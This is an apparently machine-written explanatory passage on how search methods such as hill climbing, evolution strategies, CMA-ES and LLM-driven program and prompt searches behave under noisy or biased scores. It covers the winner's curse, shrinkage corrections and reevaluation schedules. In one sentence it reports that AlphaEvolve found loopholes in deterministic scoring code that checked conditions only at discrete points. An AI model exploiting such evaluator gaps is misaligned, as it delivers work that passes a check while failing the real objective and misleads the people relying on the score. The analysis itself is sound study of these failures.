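# Searching with noisy and proxy scores: how optimisation methods behave and how they fail

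## What do search methods do, and how can their scores be wrong?

A search method proposes candidate solutions, scores them and uses the scores to decide what to keep or try next. A candidate can be a list of numbers, a computer program or a paragraph of instructions for a language model. Engineers use search methods when they can test a candidate but have no formula for the best one. Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, calls this the black-box setting, where the scores of the candidates tried so far are the only information about the problem. Hansen measures the effort of a search by the number of evaluations it uses. Evolutionary algorithms are a large family of search methods. Their vocabulary comes from biology, and "fitness" means the score that decides selection.

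Suppose a walking robot has a controller, a small program with adjustable numbers that turns sensor readings into motor commands. An engineer wants the controller that carries the real robot furthest in ten seconds, from whatever position it starts in. That distance is the true objective. Testing thousands of controllers on the hardware would take months and wear out the motors, so she runs them in a simulator and records the simulated distance. The simulated distance is a proxy, the score that the search optimises in place of the true objective.

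### The basic methods

Random search draws controllers at random, scores each one and keeps the best. If it draws N candidates from a fixed source and then stops, it is called best-of-N. People often use best-of-N with language models, where the model writes N answers and a scoring rule picks one. Earlier scores don't affect later draws, so the hundredth candidate is on average no better than the first.

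Hill climbing does use what it has found. It holds one candidate, the incumbent, and compares new ones against it. Antipov and Doerr (2024), in *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It*, analyse a very simple version, the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, which has one parent and one offspring:

1. Pick a random candidate, score it and make it the incumbent.
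2. Copy the incumbent with a small random change (a mutation).
3. Score the copy.
4. If the copy scores at least as well, it becomes the incumbent. Otherwise discard it.
5. Go back to step 2.

Step 4 doesn't specify whether the algorithm reuses the incumbent's old score in the next comparison or rescores the incumbent each time. This choice matters a great deal when scores are noisy, but makes no difference when they are exact.

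A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidates instead of one incumbent. In each generation it selects candidates with good scores, makes altered copies of them by mutation (and usually also by recombining parts of two parents), scores the offspring and selects again. Because several lines of descent continue at once, one unlucky score does not stop the algorithm from exploring a region.

An evolution strategy, or ES, searches over a vector of numerical parameters θ, such as all the adjustable numbers in the controller. Many forms exist. In the one that Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, applied to simulated robots and Atari games, no individual candidate survives a round. The algorithm draws N random vectors ε₁, ε₂ and so on, with every entry from a standard normal distribution. It scores the perturbed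 parameters θ + σεᵢ, where the perturbation scale σ sets the size of the changes, and calls the result Fᵢ. Then it moves θ by a weighted sum of the perturbations:

θ(new) = θ + α · 1/(Nσ) · Σᵢ Fᵢ εᵢ

The learning rate α sets the length of the step. Perturbations with higher scores get more weight, so θ tends to move in their direction. On average, the weighted sum of perturbations points uphill on a smoothed version of the score, in which each point's value is the mean score of its random neighbourhood. The method therefore needs no derivatives of the simulator.

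Salimans and colleagues also evaluated perturbations in plus-and-minus pairs, which makes the estimate less variable. If N counts pairs, there are 2N evaluations and the update becomes:

θ(new) = θ + α · 1/(2Nσ) · Σᵢ [F(θ + σεᵢ) − F(θ − σεᵢ)] εᵢ

Suppose the controller has a single parameter, σ is 0.1, and one pair with ε = 1 gives distances of 3.2 and 2.8 metres. The estimated slope is 0.4/0.2, or 2 metres per unit, and a learning rate of 0.01 moves the parameter up by 0.02. Now suppose each measured distance has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. The measured difference will have the wrong sign about one time in six, which moves the parameter the wrong way. Over many pairs, these errors partly cancel in the sum.

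CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) also adapts where it samples. It draws candidates from a normal distribution around a mean, ranks them by score, and moves the mean to a weighted average of the better ones (commonly about the top half, with larger weights for higher ranks). As Hansen describes it, the algorithm then updates a covariance matrix, which sets the shape of the sampling cloud, and separately adjusts the cloud's overall size. If the robot stays upright only when hip and knee settings change together, a round cloud of samples would mostly produce falls. CMA-ES stretches the cloud along the direction in which both settings change, so more of its samples are worth testing. The full matrix has d(d + 1)/2 distinct entries for d parameters, which is 55 for ten parameters and about 500 billion for a million.

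In recent program searches, a language model proposes the changes. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the problem of finding a network on 50 points that has as many links as possible but no triangles or cycles of length four. Ordinary hill climbing would add or remove one link at a time. The paper's system, AlphaEvolve, instead keeps a population of programs. It shows some of the better ones to a language model, which writes modified versions, and an evaluator runs each new program and scores the output. In the mode used most, each program is itself a search procedure with a fixed time budget, such as 100 seconds, rather than a direct construction of the network. Its score is that of the best object it finds.

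The same loop can also be applied to text. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026), a language model rewrites its own instructions. Each round, it sees the current instruction and four failures, and proposes four rewrites. The loop scores the rewrites on a selection set of n test items and adopts the best one if it beats the current instruction on those items. The mutations are no longer blind, but the loop still decides which to keep by comparing measured scores.

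### Three kinds of error

A simple way to take a measured score apart is to write it as a sum:

measured score = true objective + proxy bias + fixed-set error + evaluation noise

The last three terms respond to different remedies, and the robot can show each of them.

Evaluation noise is random error that changes each time a candidate is evaluated. If the simulator places the robot in a fresh random starting position on every run, the same controller may walk 3.4 metres once and 2.5 metres the next time. *Noisy Evolutionary Optimization Algorithms* (Rakshit, Konar and Das, 2016) describes how a good candidate with an unlucky score drops out and a poor one with a lucky score takes its place. Averaging helps because the standard error of the mean falls with the square root of the number of runs. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.6 metres, averaging nine runs reduces the error to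 0.2 metres, and thirty-six reduce it to 0.1. Each run from a fresh position is also a new test item, so repeating the measurement here is the same as adding items. A simulator with better physics would not help, since the scatter comes from the starting positions and the real robot would show it too.

To avoid this scatter, the engineer may draw 20 starting positions once and score every controller from those same 20. Comparisons become steadier, and if the simulator is deterministic, scoring a controller again returns exactly the same number. That agreement does not make the score accurate, because an average over 20 positions still differs from the average over all possible positions. This difference, called fixed-set error, is typically 0.6/√20, or about 0.13 metres, for a controller chosen without reference to the 20. Neither repeated scoring nor a perfect simulator reduces it if the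 starting positions stay the same. Using more positions does, but halving the error takes 80 positions instead of 20.

Selection makes fixed-set error worse than that calculation suggests, because the search favours controllers that happen to suit the chosen positions. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version of this result in which the test items are simulator settings, each with its own friction and masses. In expectation, the best average score over n sampled settings is at least as high as the best average score any controller could achieve over the full distribution. The expected excess cannot grow as n increases.

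The number of training cases needed depends on the task. In *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) trained simulated arms on small fixed sets of random seeds and tested them on 100 unseen ones. Five training seeds were enough for an arm that throws a ball into a box. When there were five randomly placed boxes and only one counted, the arm still did worse on unseen seeds than on its training seeds, even after training on 100. The study used reinforcement learning rather than evolution, but any method that adjusts a controller to a finite set of cases faces the same problem.

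Proxy bias is the systematic part of a score's error. Suppose the simulator has the wrong friction, so that simulated feet grip where real feet slide. The engineer can average over a million fresh starting positions and get a precise estimate of distance that is still wrong for the real robot. Only a better evaluator helps, such as a simulator with corrected friction or tests on the real robot. Jin and Branke (2005), in *Evolutionary Optimization in Uncertain Environments*, make the same distinction between noise and systematic error for models that stand in for an expensive score. Once such a model is built, its error is deterministic, so sampling it again cannot reduce the error.

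The bias can be very large. In *Crossing the Reality Gap*, Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013) evolved gaits for a four-legged robot in simulation and then tested the best ones on the real robot. Over ten runs, the best gaits averaged 1,294 millimetres in simulation and 411 in reality. They attributed most of the gap to the simulator's poor modelling of contact with the ground, especially slipping. Because the controller had only two parameters, they could also map the whole search space, using 5,500 trials in simulation and 5,500 on the real robot. The simulated map had four main peaks, but the real one seemed to have only one important peak, which overlapped with just one of the four. The simulator was still useful in other parts of the search space, where many controllers walked more than 900 millimetres both in simulation and in reality.

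That unevenness makes proxy bias hard to express as one number. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) describes a measure of how well simulated performance correlates with real performance. A high correlation across ordinary controllers is encouraging, but the error can still be large for the one controller that the search picks.

| Error | Robot example | Score the same candidate again | Add test items | Improve the evaluator |
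|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation noise | New random start on every run | Reduces it | Reduces it | Helps only if the new evaluator scatters less |
| Fixed-set error | The same 20 starts every time | No effect | Reduces it | No effect |
| Proxy bias | Wrong friction | No effect | No effect | Reduces it |

Most real scores contain more than one kind of error. When a language model answers 16 questions under a candidate instruction, its answers may vary from run to run, the 16 questions are a small fixed set, and they may not resemble what users ask. The amount of each kind also depends on how the engineer sets up the test. If she does not know the floor's true friction, she can draw many values from a plausible range instead of trusting one, as Muratore and colleagues do. More samples can then reduce part of what was proxy bias, provided the range includes the real floor's friction.

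A deterministic evaluator removes evaluation noise, but its scores can still be wrong. AlphaEvolve's evaluators are deterministic, and Georgiev and colleagues still saw the system find loopholes, for instance where the scoring code checked a condition such as positivity only at discrete points.

### Three kinds of harm

Errors in the score can slow a search down, so that the engineer needs many more simulations to get a good controller. In mathematical results, the slowdown can be severe. Antipov and Doerr discuss LeadingOnes, a standard test problem in which each candidate is a string of L bits, scored by the number of ones before the first zero. Noise flips bits before scoring, with probability p that at least one flips. If hill climbing scores the incumbent again in every round, the expected number of rounds is of order L² multiplied by an exponential factor, whose exponent is of order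 pL² until it levels off at order L. For a string of 100 bits, noise in one evaluation out of 10,000 gives an exponent of order 1, which is harmless. Noise in one out of 100 gives an exponent of order 100, which makes the search too slow to be practical. A single flipped bit near the front can give an excellent incumbent a very low score for one round, and a far worse copy then replaces it. The result depends on the repeated scoring and on a test problem in which one early bit can reduce the whole score to zero, so it shows how severe the slowdown can be but doesn't predict what will happen with a robot.

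The winning controller has the highest measured score partly because it is good and partly because its measurement errors were favourable, so its score tends to overstate its quality. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. In the main experiments of Hu and Tang, which reused 16 selection items, the final score exceeded accuracy on held-out items by 13 to 20 percentage points. The chosen candidate may still be the best one available. If all the engineer's controllers were equally good, picking the luckiest would not give her a worse controller, but the distance she reported would be wrong. A held-out set, whose items never influenced selection, gives an unbiased estimate for the final candidate. It corrects for luck with starting positions but not for the simulator's incorrect friction, because even a test on a thousand unseen positions would still measure distance in the faulty simulator.

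A search can return something worse than it started with. Noise alone can cause this when most proposed changes are harmful. Hu and Tang model an extreme case in which every proposed change lowers true performance by the same amount and each round uses fresh test items. Sometimes a lucky measurement makes a harmful change look like an improvement, and the search accepts it. If each change lowers true performance by one percentage point and the search accepts a change in 30% of rounds, performance falls by about six points over 20 rounds, while the log records a gain at every acceptance. The evidence from actual runs is weaker. Hu and Tang saw such a decline in exploratory runs, but it did not recur in the larger study whose design they had registered in advance.

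Proxy bias can lead to the same result without bad luck. Mouret and colleagues regard gaits of more than 900 millimetres as comparable to hand-tuned ones, so an engineer who replaced a hand-tuned gait with the one that scored best in simulation would on average have lost more than half the distance. Results on the real robot varied widely, with a standard deviation of 425 millimetres. A longer search in the same simulator does not protect against this loss, because past some point the true objective can fall while the proxy score rises, a pattern discussed as Goodhart's law. The simulated scores would not show the problem, so the engineer would discover it only by running the controller on the real floor.

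## Why does the winning candidate look better than it is?

Suppose three options are each worth zero, and an analyst measures each one once, with a normally distributed error of mean zero and standard deviation one. The highest of her three scores will average 0.85, so if she picks the option with that score, its value will fall short of her estimate by 0.85 on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) use this example in *The Optimizer's Curse* to explain why decision-makers so often find that a chosen project falls short of its forecast.

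Each measurement is unbiased, so the scores of an option chosen in advance would average its true value of zero over many measurements. But the winner is chosen by its score, so the errors help decide which option wins. If two options are each worth zero and their errors are either +1 or −1 with equal probability, there are four equally likely outcomes. Three have a best score of +1 and one has a best score of −1, so the best score averages 0.5.

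The winner's score overstates its value by less when the options' true values differ, because chance then decides the winner less often. Smith and Winkler published corrected figures in 2007, after a reader noticed an error in their simulation. When the true values of the three options are one error standard deviation apart, the overstatement averages 0.54 and the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time. When they are two standard deviations apart, the overstatement averages 0.21 and she picks the best option 92% of the time. The original paper gave overstatements of 0.22 and 0.05, which made the overstatement seem to shrink much faster than it does.

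The older name, winner's curse, comes from auctions. When several firms bid for a building contract, the lowest bidder has probably underestimated the cost.

### The size of the overstatement

The general case depends on the number of candidates (K), the standard deviation of their true values (s), and the standard deviation of the measurement error (e). We assume that true values and errors are normally distributed and that the errors are independent of each other and of the true values.

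1. Variances of independent quantities add, so the measured scores have a standard deviation of √(s² + e²).
2. The highest of K draws from a standard normal distribution lies on average κ_K above the mean. The value of κ_K is about 1.03 for four draws and 1.77 for sixteen. The winner's measured lead over the average candidate is therefore κ_K · √(s² + e²).
3. A candidate's true lead is on average the fraction s²/(s² + e²) of its measured lead, since that is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences. Selection uses only the scores, so the fraction applies to the winner as well.

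Subtracting the true lead from the measured lead gives the overstatement:

overstatement = κ_K · e²/√(s² + e²)

Hu and Tang prove a slightly more general version.

Suppose an engineer has sixteen candidate instructions for a language model. Their true accuracies average 80%, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. She scores each one on its own fresh set of 100 questions, with an error of about 4 points. The scores then have a standard deviation of √20, or 4.47 points, and the winner's score is on average 1.77 standard deviations, or 7.9 points, above the average. Real differences account for only 4/20 of the variance in scores, so the winner's true accuracy is on average 1.6 points above the average. The winner therefore scores about 87.9% when its true accuracy is about 81.6%, an overstatement of 6.3 points.

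If she tests the winner on 100 new questions, it will score 81.6% on average. This drop is called regression to the mean. It happens because luck raised the winner's first score, not because the instruction has stopped working.

The overstatement differs from the accuracy lost by choosing the wrong candidate. If the engineer could see the true accuracies, she would pick the best of the sixteen, which on average lies 3.5 points above the mean. Because of noise, the candidate she picks is on average about two points less accurate than that, and its reported score is more than six points too high.

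The following figures keep s at 2 points and change the number of candidates and the error:

| Candidates | Questions for each | Error (e) | Measured lead | True lead | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 4 | 4.6 | 0.9 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 100 | 4 | 7.9 | 1.6 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 100 | 4 | 11.2 | 2.2 | 9.0 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 4 | 14.5 | 2.9 | 11.6 |
| 16 | 25 | 8 | 14.6 | 0.9 | 13.7 |
| 16 | 400 | 2 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

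Adding candidates increases the true lead and the overstatement in the same proportion, but slowly. Going from four candidates to a thousand roughly triples both. Asking each candidate more questions raises the true lead and reduces the overstatement. When the candidates hardly differ, the overstatement is close to κ_K times e. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011) quotes a textbook figure of about twice the standard deviation of the error for 30 equally good options. People sometimes replace κ_K with √(2 ln K), but this works only for very large K. For four candidates, it gives 1.67 instead of 1.03.

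Animal breeders call this result the breeder's equation, R = h²S. The selection differential S is how far the selected parents exceed the flock average, and the response R is how far their offspring exceed it. The heritability h² is the share of the variation that parents pass on. If the chosen hens and cocks weigh 500 grams more than average and the heritability is 0.2, their chicks will grow to about 100 grams above average. The other 400 grams came from good feed and other advantages that the chicks don't inherit. In a search, s²/(s² + e²) corresponds to heritability and a test on fresh questions to the next generation.

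### Shared errors and acceptance

The engineer would more likely give all sixteen instructions the same 100 questions. If the questions happen to be easy, every score rises, and this shared error doesn't affect which instruction wins. Only the part of the error that differs between candidates enters the formula for the lead. If half of the error variance of 16 is shared, the measured lead is 6.1 points, the true lead is 2.0 and the overstatement is 4.1, so using common questions improves both the choice and the estimate. Half is a realistic share, since Hu and Tang found values close to it in their prompt rewrites.

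The shared error still affects the reported accuracy. On fresh questions it averages zero, so it does not add to the expected overstatement. But in a single test it can easily move all sixteen scores up or down by about 3 points, and comparing the instructions with each other will not reveal this shift. The shared error also may not average zero if a search reuses the questions it used to select its incumbent.

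Acceptance rules create their own bias, even when there is only one candidate. Suppose the measurement error has standard deviation e, a change lowers true performance by e, and the search accepts any change that measures as an improvement. The change is accepted only if the error favours it by more than one standard deviation, which happens about 16% of the time. The error averages zero over all trials but 1.53e over the accepted ones, as Hu and Tang calculate. If e is 4 points, a change that lowers accuracy by 4 points is therefore recorded, when accepted, as an average gain of about 2 points.

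The overstatement is smaller for better changes, because they need less luck to pass. The average error among accepted trials is 0.80e for a change with no effect and 0.29e for one that truly gains e. The gains recorded in a log of accepted changes are therefore most overstated when most proposals are harmful.

### Whether to pick the top score anyway

This inflation is not a reason for the engineer to have picked a different instruction. The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in a blog post also called *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse affects the estimate, not the decision. Suppose all sixteen candidates have the same measurement error and nothing but their scores distinguishes them beforehand. Each candidate's corrected value is then the average score plus a fixed fraction of its measured lead over that average, so a higher score always gives a higher corrected value. The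 second-best instruction has a less inflated score, but its expected accuracy is still lower than the winner's.

Correcting for noise can change the ranking of candidates when their scores have different errors. Suppose the instructions' true accuracies average 80%, with a standard deviation of 2 points. One instruction scores 90% on 25 questions, and another scores 85% on 400. The first score has a standard error of 8 points, so only 4/68 of its 10-point lead over the average is expected to be real, which gives an expected accuracy of 80.6%. The second has a standard error of 2 points, so the fraction is 4/8 and the expected accuracy is 82.5%. The engineer should choose the second. Searches that give promising candidates extra tests often have this problem because they compare scores of very different precision.

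Prior knowledge can also change the ranking. If one of the instructions comes from a source whose earlier proposals were usually poor, its score should count for less than an equal score from a better source.

Choosing the best new candidate is also separate from deciding whether it should replace the incumbent. Suppose proposed changes have an average effect μ with spread s, and their measurements have independent errors of size e. Hu and Tang show that the search should accept the best candidate only if its measured gain exceeds −μe²/s². When most changes do harm, μ is negative and the threshold is above zero. For example, if μ is −1 point, s is 2 points and e is 4 points, the threshold is 4 points. Reducing e to 2 points lowers it to 1 point. Accepting every positive measured gain is optimal only if proposals are neutral on average. The rule optimises only the next step and assumes fresh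 test items. When test items were reused, the calibrated rules that Hu and Tang tried did not improve complete runs.

The bias is in the same direction in every decision, so it doesn't average out over many decisions as ordinary measurement error does. Gelman's post considers a decision-maker who chooses between two options in each of many separate situations. If she always picks the better-looking option and averages the winning estimates, she overestimates the value of the whole plan. When the two options are always equally good and the errors have a standard deviation of one, the average excess is 0.56, whether there are ten situations or ten thousand. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) makes the same point about company records of past experiments, where the bias remains even with infinitely many experiments if each has a finite sample.

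### Correcting the score

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction. The analyst first writes down a prior, a probability distribution for the true values before any measurement. She then describes how accurate the measurements are, combines the two with Bayes' rule, and ranks the options by the resulting averages instead of the raw scores. With normal distributions, this is the calculation from the worked example:

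corrected value = prior mean + s²/(s² + e²) · (score − prior mean)

The correction pulls every score towards the prior mean, so statisticians call it shrinkage. A winner at 87.9% shrinks to 81.6%. The formula needs no extra term for the number of candidates. A larger field produces a higher winning score, and the formula takes more points off a higher score. Selection adds no further bias because it depends only on scores that the calculation already uses. An Amazon paper, *Overcoming the winner's curse*, proves this for features that a company launches after their measured effects pass a threshold. If the prior is correct, the corrected estimate of their total effect is unbiased, and its confidence intervals contain the true total as often as they should.

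The method depends heavily on the prior being correct. Commenters on Muehlhauser's essay objected that the method only replaces one set of estimates with another, which has its own assumptions and could hide old mistakes. The usual reply is to estimate the prior from the candidates themselves. The engineer's sixteen scores should have a variance of about 20. If she knows that error contributes 16, she can subtract that to get an s² of about 4.

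Sixteen scores are too few to estimate s² reliably this way. In about a third of such groups, the measured variance will be below 16, and the subtraction will give a negative s². In others, the measured variance will be 27 or more. The engineer would then estimate s² at 11 or more and keep at least 41% of the winner's measured lead, when the right figure is 20%. Data from earlier searches can make the estimate more stable if the earlier candidates resemble the new ones.

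A wrong noise estimate can do even more damage. Suppose she estimates the error by running each instruction twice on the same questions. The two runs differ only by evaluation noise, so she misses the fixed-set error and concludes that e is 2 points instead of 4. She subtracts 4 from 20, attributes the remaining 16 to real differences and keeps 80% of the lead, which gives a corrected estimate of 86.3%. Shrinkage also can't remove an error that all the candidates share, because that error doesn't affect the differences between them. A held-out set avoids these assumptions, but it requires extra questions and has its own sampling error.

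### A measurement from online experiments

Internet companies provide good data on the winner's curse because they run many experiments. In an A/B test, a random group of users sees a new feature, another sees the old version, and the company compares the two. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) point out in *Valuing Winners* that decision-makers often deploy the version that performed best. The measured effects of launched features can then add up to more than the company really gained.

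Deng, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Post-selection Inference in A/B Testing*, measured this bias using 1,026 experiments by a single product team. They randomly split the users in each experiment into two halves, creating two smaller experiments. They then selected the 168 experiments in which the first half showed an effect on user engagement with a p-value below 0.1, a fairly lenient threshold for statistical significance. If none of the new features had any effect, about 103 experiments would have passed by chance.

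The second half served as a held-out set, and its estimates were on average closer to zero, so the first half had exaggerated both positive and negative effects. The bias was larger in experiments with samples below about twenty million, as the formula predicts. Even very large samples don't remove the winner's curse when the effects are tiny. The test somewhat overstates the bias in the team's ordinary decisions, because estimates from half the users are noisier than the estimates from all of them that the team would normally use.

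*Winner's Curse* (Lee and Shen, 2018) presents a way to correct the total estimated effect of launched features. According to Deng and colleagues, the method calculates the error that selection is expected to add and subtracts it from the total. The calculation requires the true effects, which are unknown, so it uses the measured ones. The method can correct the total for a group of features but not the estimate for any single feature. In *Use multilevel modeling to correct for the "winner's curse"*, a response to a blog post by Shen, Gelman recommended a multilevel model, which estimates the prior and the individual effects together.

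The split experiments also show what kind of prior such a model would need. With a normal prior, every estimate shrinks by the same percentage, however large it is. Deng and colleagues found that small effects shrank almost to nothing, while the largest needed little adjustment. This pattern suggests that most features have almost no effect and a few have large ones. Deng and colleagues also report from experience that in a mature product, 70% to 80% of experiments have no chance of moving a metric such as revenue.

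A Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal, fits this pattern better. In the engineer's example, the typical winner's lead of 7.9 points shrinks to about 1.6 under either the normal prior or a Laplace prior with the same mean and spread. A lead of 20 points would shrink to 4 under the normal prior but only to about 9 under the Laplace. The choice of prior therefore matters most for rare, very large leads, where past data are scarcest. The figure of 9 points also assumes that the measurement errors are normal. If they were heavy-tailed, such a large lead would be much more likely to be an accident.

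## Should a search repeat its measurements, test more candidates or ignore the noise?

Suppose an engineer can run 64 evaluations and wants one good candidate. The candidates' true values have a standard deviation s of 2 points, and each evaluation adds independent random error with a standard deviation e of 4 points. She can test 64 candidates once each, or test fewer and average several scores for each. A larger group is more likely to contain an excellent candidate, but she is more likely to recognise it if she has more scores for each one.

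Averaging m scores divides the error variance by m. Putting that into the earlier formula for the winner's true lead gives:

true gain = κ_K · s²/√(s² + e²/m), with K · m = 64

| Candidates (K) | Evaluations each (m) | True gain | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 2.1 | 8.4 |
| 32 | 2 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| 16 | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.8 | 0.5 |

The best split is sixteen candidates tested four times each, although halving or doubling the number of candidates reduces the gain by at most 7%. She should repeat tests more when they are noisier. If e is 1 point, she should test all 64 candidates once, and if it is 8 points, she should test eight candidates eight times each. The calculation ignores the time or compute needed to produce candidates. If a language model has to write each one, and this takes significant time or compute, she should test fewer candidates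 more times each.

### What repetition costs over many rounds

Most searches run for many rounds, and evaluations used for repetition leave fewer rounds. Suppose the winner of each round becomes the starting point for the next, new candidates scatter around it with the same spread of 2 points, and changes are neutral on average. One round of sixteen candidates tested four times each still gains 2.5 points. The same 64 evaluations could cover four rounds of eight candidates tested twice each, which gain 6.6 points in total, or sixteen rounds of four candidates tested once each, which gain 14.7.

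This advantage depends on the quality of the proposals. If the average change lowers the true value by 1 point, the three plans yield +1.5, +2.6 and −1.3 points. The third plan loses because picking the best of four single scores recovers only 0.9 points per round, less than the average change takes away. The calculation also assumes that the search always moves to the new winner and that improvements don't become harder to find.

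*Depth over Fidelity in Fixed-Budget Noisy Evolution Strategies* (Wang and Lu, 2026) describes the choice as a trade-off between depth (the number of rounds a search completes) and fidelity (the accuracy of the ranking within each round). With 40 parameters, CMA-ES tests 15 candidates per round by default. A budget of 4,000 evaluations allows 266 rounds, but only 26 if each candidate's score is the average of ten measurements. CMA-ES needs many rounds to learn the shape of the distribution it samples from, so cutting the number of rounds limits this learning as well as the number of moves.

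The closer two candidates are, the more evaluations it takes to rank them reliably. If they truly differ by 4 points and e is 4, six evaluations of each will put them in the right order 95% of the time. If they differ by 1 point, she needs 87 of each, because the number required is inversely proportional to the square of the gap. Wang and Lu point out that the comparisons that matter most in CMA-ES are often close. They decide which candidates fall just inside or just outside the selected group, and the gaps there shrink as the sampling cloud contracts.

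### Larger populations

The engineer can also score more candidates and average the good ones. CMA-ES does this when it moves its mean towards the better half of the population, a step called recombination. Dirk Arnold and Hans-Georg Beyer analysed how recombination behaves under noise, using a test problem called the sphere function, whose value is the squared distance from the optimum. For a very large number of parameters, the expected progress in one round is:

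progress = c · σ²/√(σ² + e²) − σ²/(2P)

Here P is the number of selected candidates that the strategy averages, and c is their average lead without noise, in standard deviations. Progress, the perturbation scale σ and the noise e are all measured in units of the remaining distance to the optimum divided by the number of parameters.

The first term is the true lead of the selected candidates, which noise reduces as in the breeder's equation. The second term is the loss from sideways movement. In a space with many parameters, almost all of a random step is sideways and takes the search away from the optimum. Averaging the selected candidates reduces this loss, because their sideways parts point in different directions and largely cancel, while the useful part of their steps, which they tend to share, remains.

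Suppose e is 4 units and the engineer has 40 evaluations:

- Ten candidates scored four times each, with the best three averaged, give progress of 1.2 units.
- Four successive rounds of ten candidates scored once give 1.7 units in total.
- A single round of 40 candidates scored once, with the best twelve averaged, gives 7.1 units.

These figures use the best perturbation scale for each plan, which is about 14 units for 40 candidates and 3.5 for ten candidates scored four times. Averaging twelve candidates makes large steps safe, and large steps produce bigger true differences between candidates, which noise is less likely to hide. The formula holds only when the population is much smaller than the number of parameters, so a search over ten parameters would gain far less from 40 candidates.

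### Methods that adjust to the noise

The engineer rarely knows s and e in advance, and both can change during a search. Several versions of CMA-ES therefore estimate the effect of noise as they run. Hansen and three colleagues published one of the best known, UH-CMA-ES (UH stands for uncertainty handling), in 2009. Uchida, Nishihara and Shirakawa (2024), in *CMA-ES with Adaptive Reevaluation for Multiplicative Noise*, summarise its steps:

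1. Score every candidate in the round, using the current number of repetitions.
2. Choose a few candidates at random and score them again.
3. Put the old and new scores into one ranking and count how many places lie between the two scores of each rescored candidate.
4. If these changes exceed a limit, multiply the number of repetitions by a fixed factor. Otherwise divide it by that factor.

If a candidate's two scores rank third and fifteenth, eleven other scores lie between them. UH-CMA-ES responds only to noise that changes the order of the scores, which makes sense because the algorithm uses only their order.

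Population-size adaptation scores each candidate once. It tracks successive moves of the sampling distribution, enlarging the population when the moves mostly cancel out and shrinking it when they point in similar directions. Learning-rate adaptation keeps the population size fixed and shortens each move when noise dominates, so that errors from many rounds can average out.

These two methods work well when the noise has the same size everywhere. Uchida and colleagues prove that the methods can lead the search towards the wrong point when the noise grows with the true value. Suppose the goal is a low cost and the noise has a standard deviation of twice the true cost. A candidate with a true cost of 1 scores below −3 about 2% of the time. A candidate with a true cost of 10 does so about 26% of the time, because its scores spread ten times as widely. A search that favours the lowest single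 scores will therefore favour the worse candidate. Averaging 100 evaluations of each candidate almost always puts the two in the right order.

In experiments on eight test functions with ten parameters, Uchida and colleagues found that the methods that repeat evaluations could still make progress under the strongest noise of this kind. Their own method splits each candidate's evaluations into two halves, calculates a move from each half and adds repetitions when the two moves disagree. It beat UH-CMA-ES on several functions but did much worse on the Ackley function. When the noise had a constant size, their method did about as well as adapting the population size or the learning rate.

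Dinu, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *An Adaptive Re-evaluation Method for Evolution Strategy under Additive Noise*, calculate the number of repetitions from an estimate of progress. Their method, AR-CMA-ES, uses a lower bound on the expected improvement in one round:

improvement ≥ constant · (b − a/m)

The quantity a grows with the noise variance, the curvature of the function and the number of parameters, and falls with the population size. The quantity b depends mainly on how steep the slope is. Because the number of evaluations in a round is proportional to m, the engineer gets the largest guaranteed improvement per evaluation by maximising b/m − a/m². The maximum is at m = 2a/b, which is twice the number of repetitions at which the guaranteed improvement is zero. Near the optimum the slope flattens and b shrinks, so the algorithm repeats each measurement more times.

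AR-CMA-ES has to estimate all these quantities. It measures the noise at one random point before the search starts and estimates the curvature from a model it fits to each round's scores. When b comes out negative, the formula gives no usable answer and the algorithm keeps its previous m.

Dinu and colleagues tested the method on ten artificial functions with 10 or 20 parameters, noise variances of 1, 10 and 100, and budgets of 10 million to 1 billion evaluations. They ran each combination 20 times, using a population of 100 for every method. With 20 parameters and 10 million evaluations, AR-CMA-ES came within 0.00004 of the optimal value in about 27% of runs. Learning-rate adaptation did so in 14%, a fixed three-stage schedule in 12%, UH-CMA-ES in 9% and population-size adaptation in none. With a billion evaluations, AR-CMA-ES and UH-CMA-ES both came within 0.00001 in about 60% of runs,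 and AR-CMA-ES succeeded more often for most other levels of precision.

The functions mostly suit the method's theory, which assumes smooth functions and normal noise of constant size. On a non-smooth version of one function, AR-CMA-ES estimated the curvature badly and ended with an error about a hundred times that of ordinary CMA-ES. The budgets also require far more evaluations than most engineers can run. At one second per evaluation, even the smallest would take almost four months on one machine.

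### Dropping weak candidates early

Racing evaluates every candidate a few times, drops those that look clearly worse and continues testing the rest. This uses few evaluations on weak candidates and gives strong ones accurate scores.

In the example with 64 evaluations, the engineer could test 32 candidates once and then give the best eight four more evaluations each. Picking the one with the highest average over its five scores gives an expected true gain of about 2.9 points, compared with 2.5 for the best even split. But with only one score each in the first round, the truly best of the 32 candidates misses the top eight more than a third of the time. A race that drops candidates more slowly makes this mistake less often but saves fewer evaluations.

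Racing is best suited to picking one winner from a fixed group. CMA-ES uses the candidates in each round only to determine where to move next, then discards them all. Ranking them precisely is therefore less valuable, and the extra evaluations still leave fewer rounds within a fixed budget.

### A test of depth against fidelity

Wang and Lu propose keeping close to one evaluation per candidate and changing the candidates' weights instead. Ordinary CMA-ES weights a candidate by its measured rank, even if that rank was luck. Their method uses the average weight the candidate would receive if the noise were redrawn many times. For example, if the best seven candidates receive equal weights, a candidate that would be among them in 60% of redraws receives 60% of that weight.

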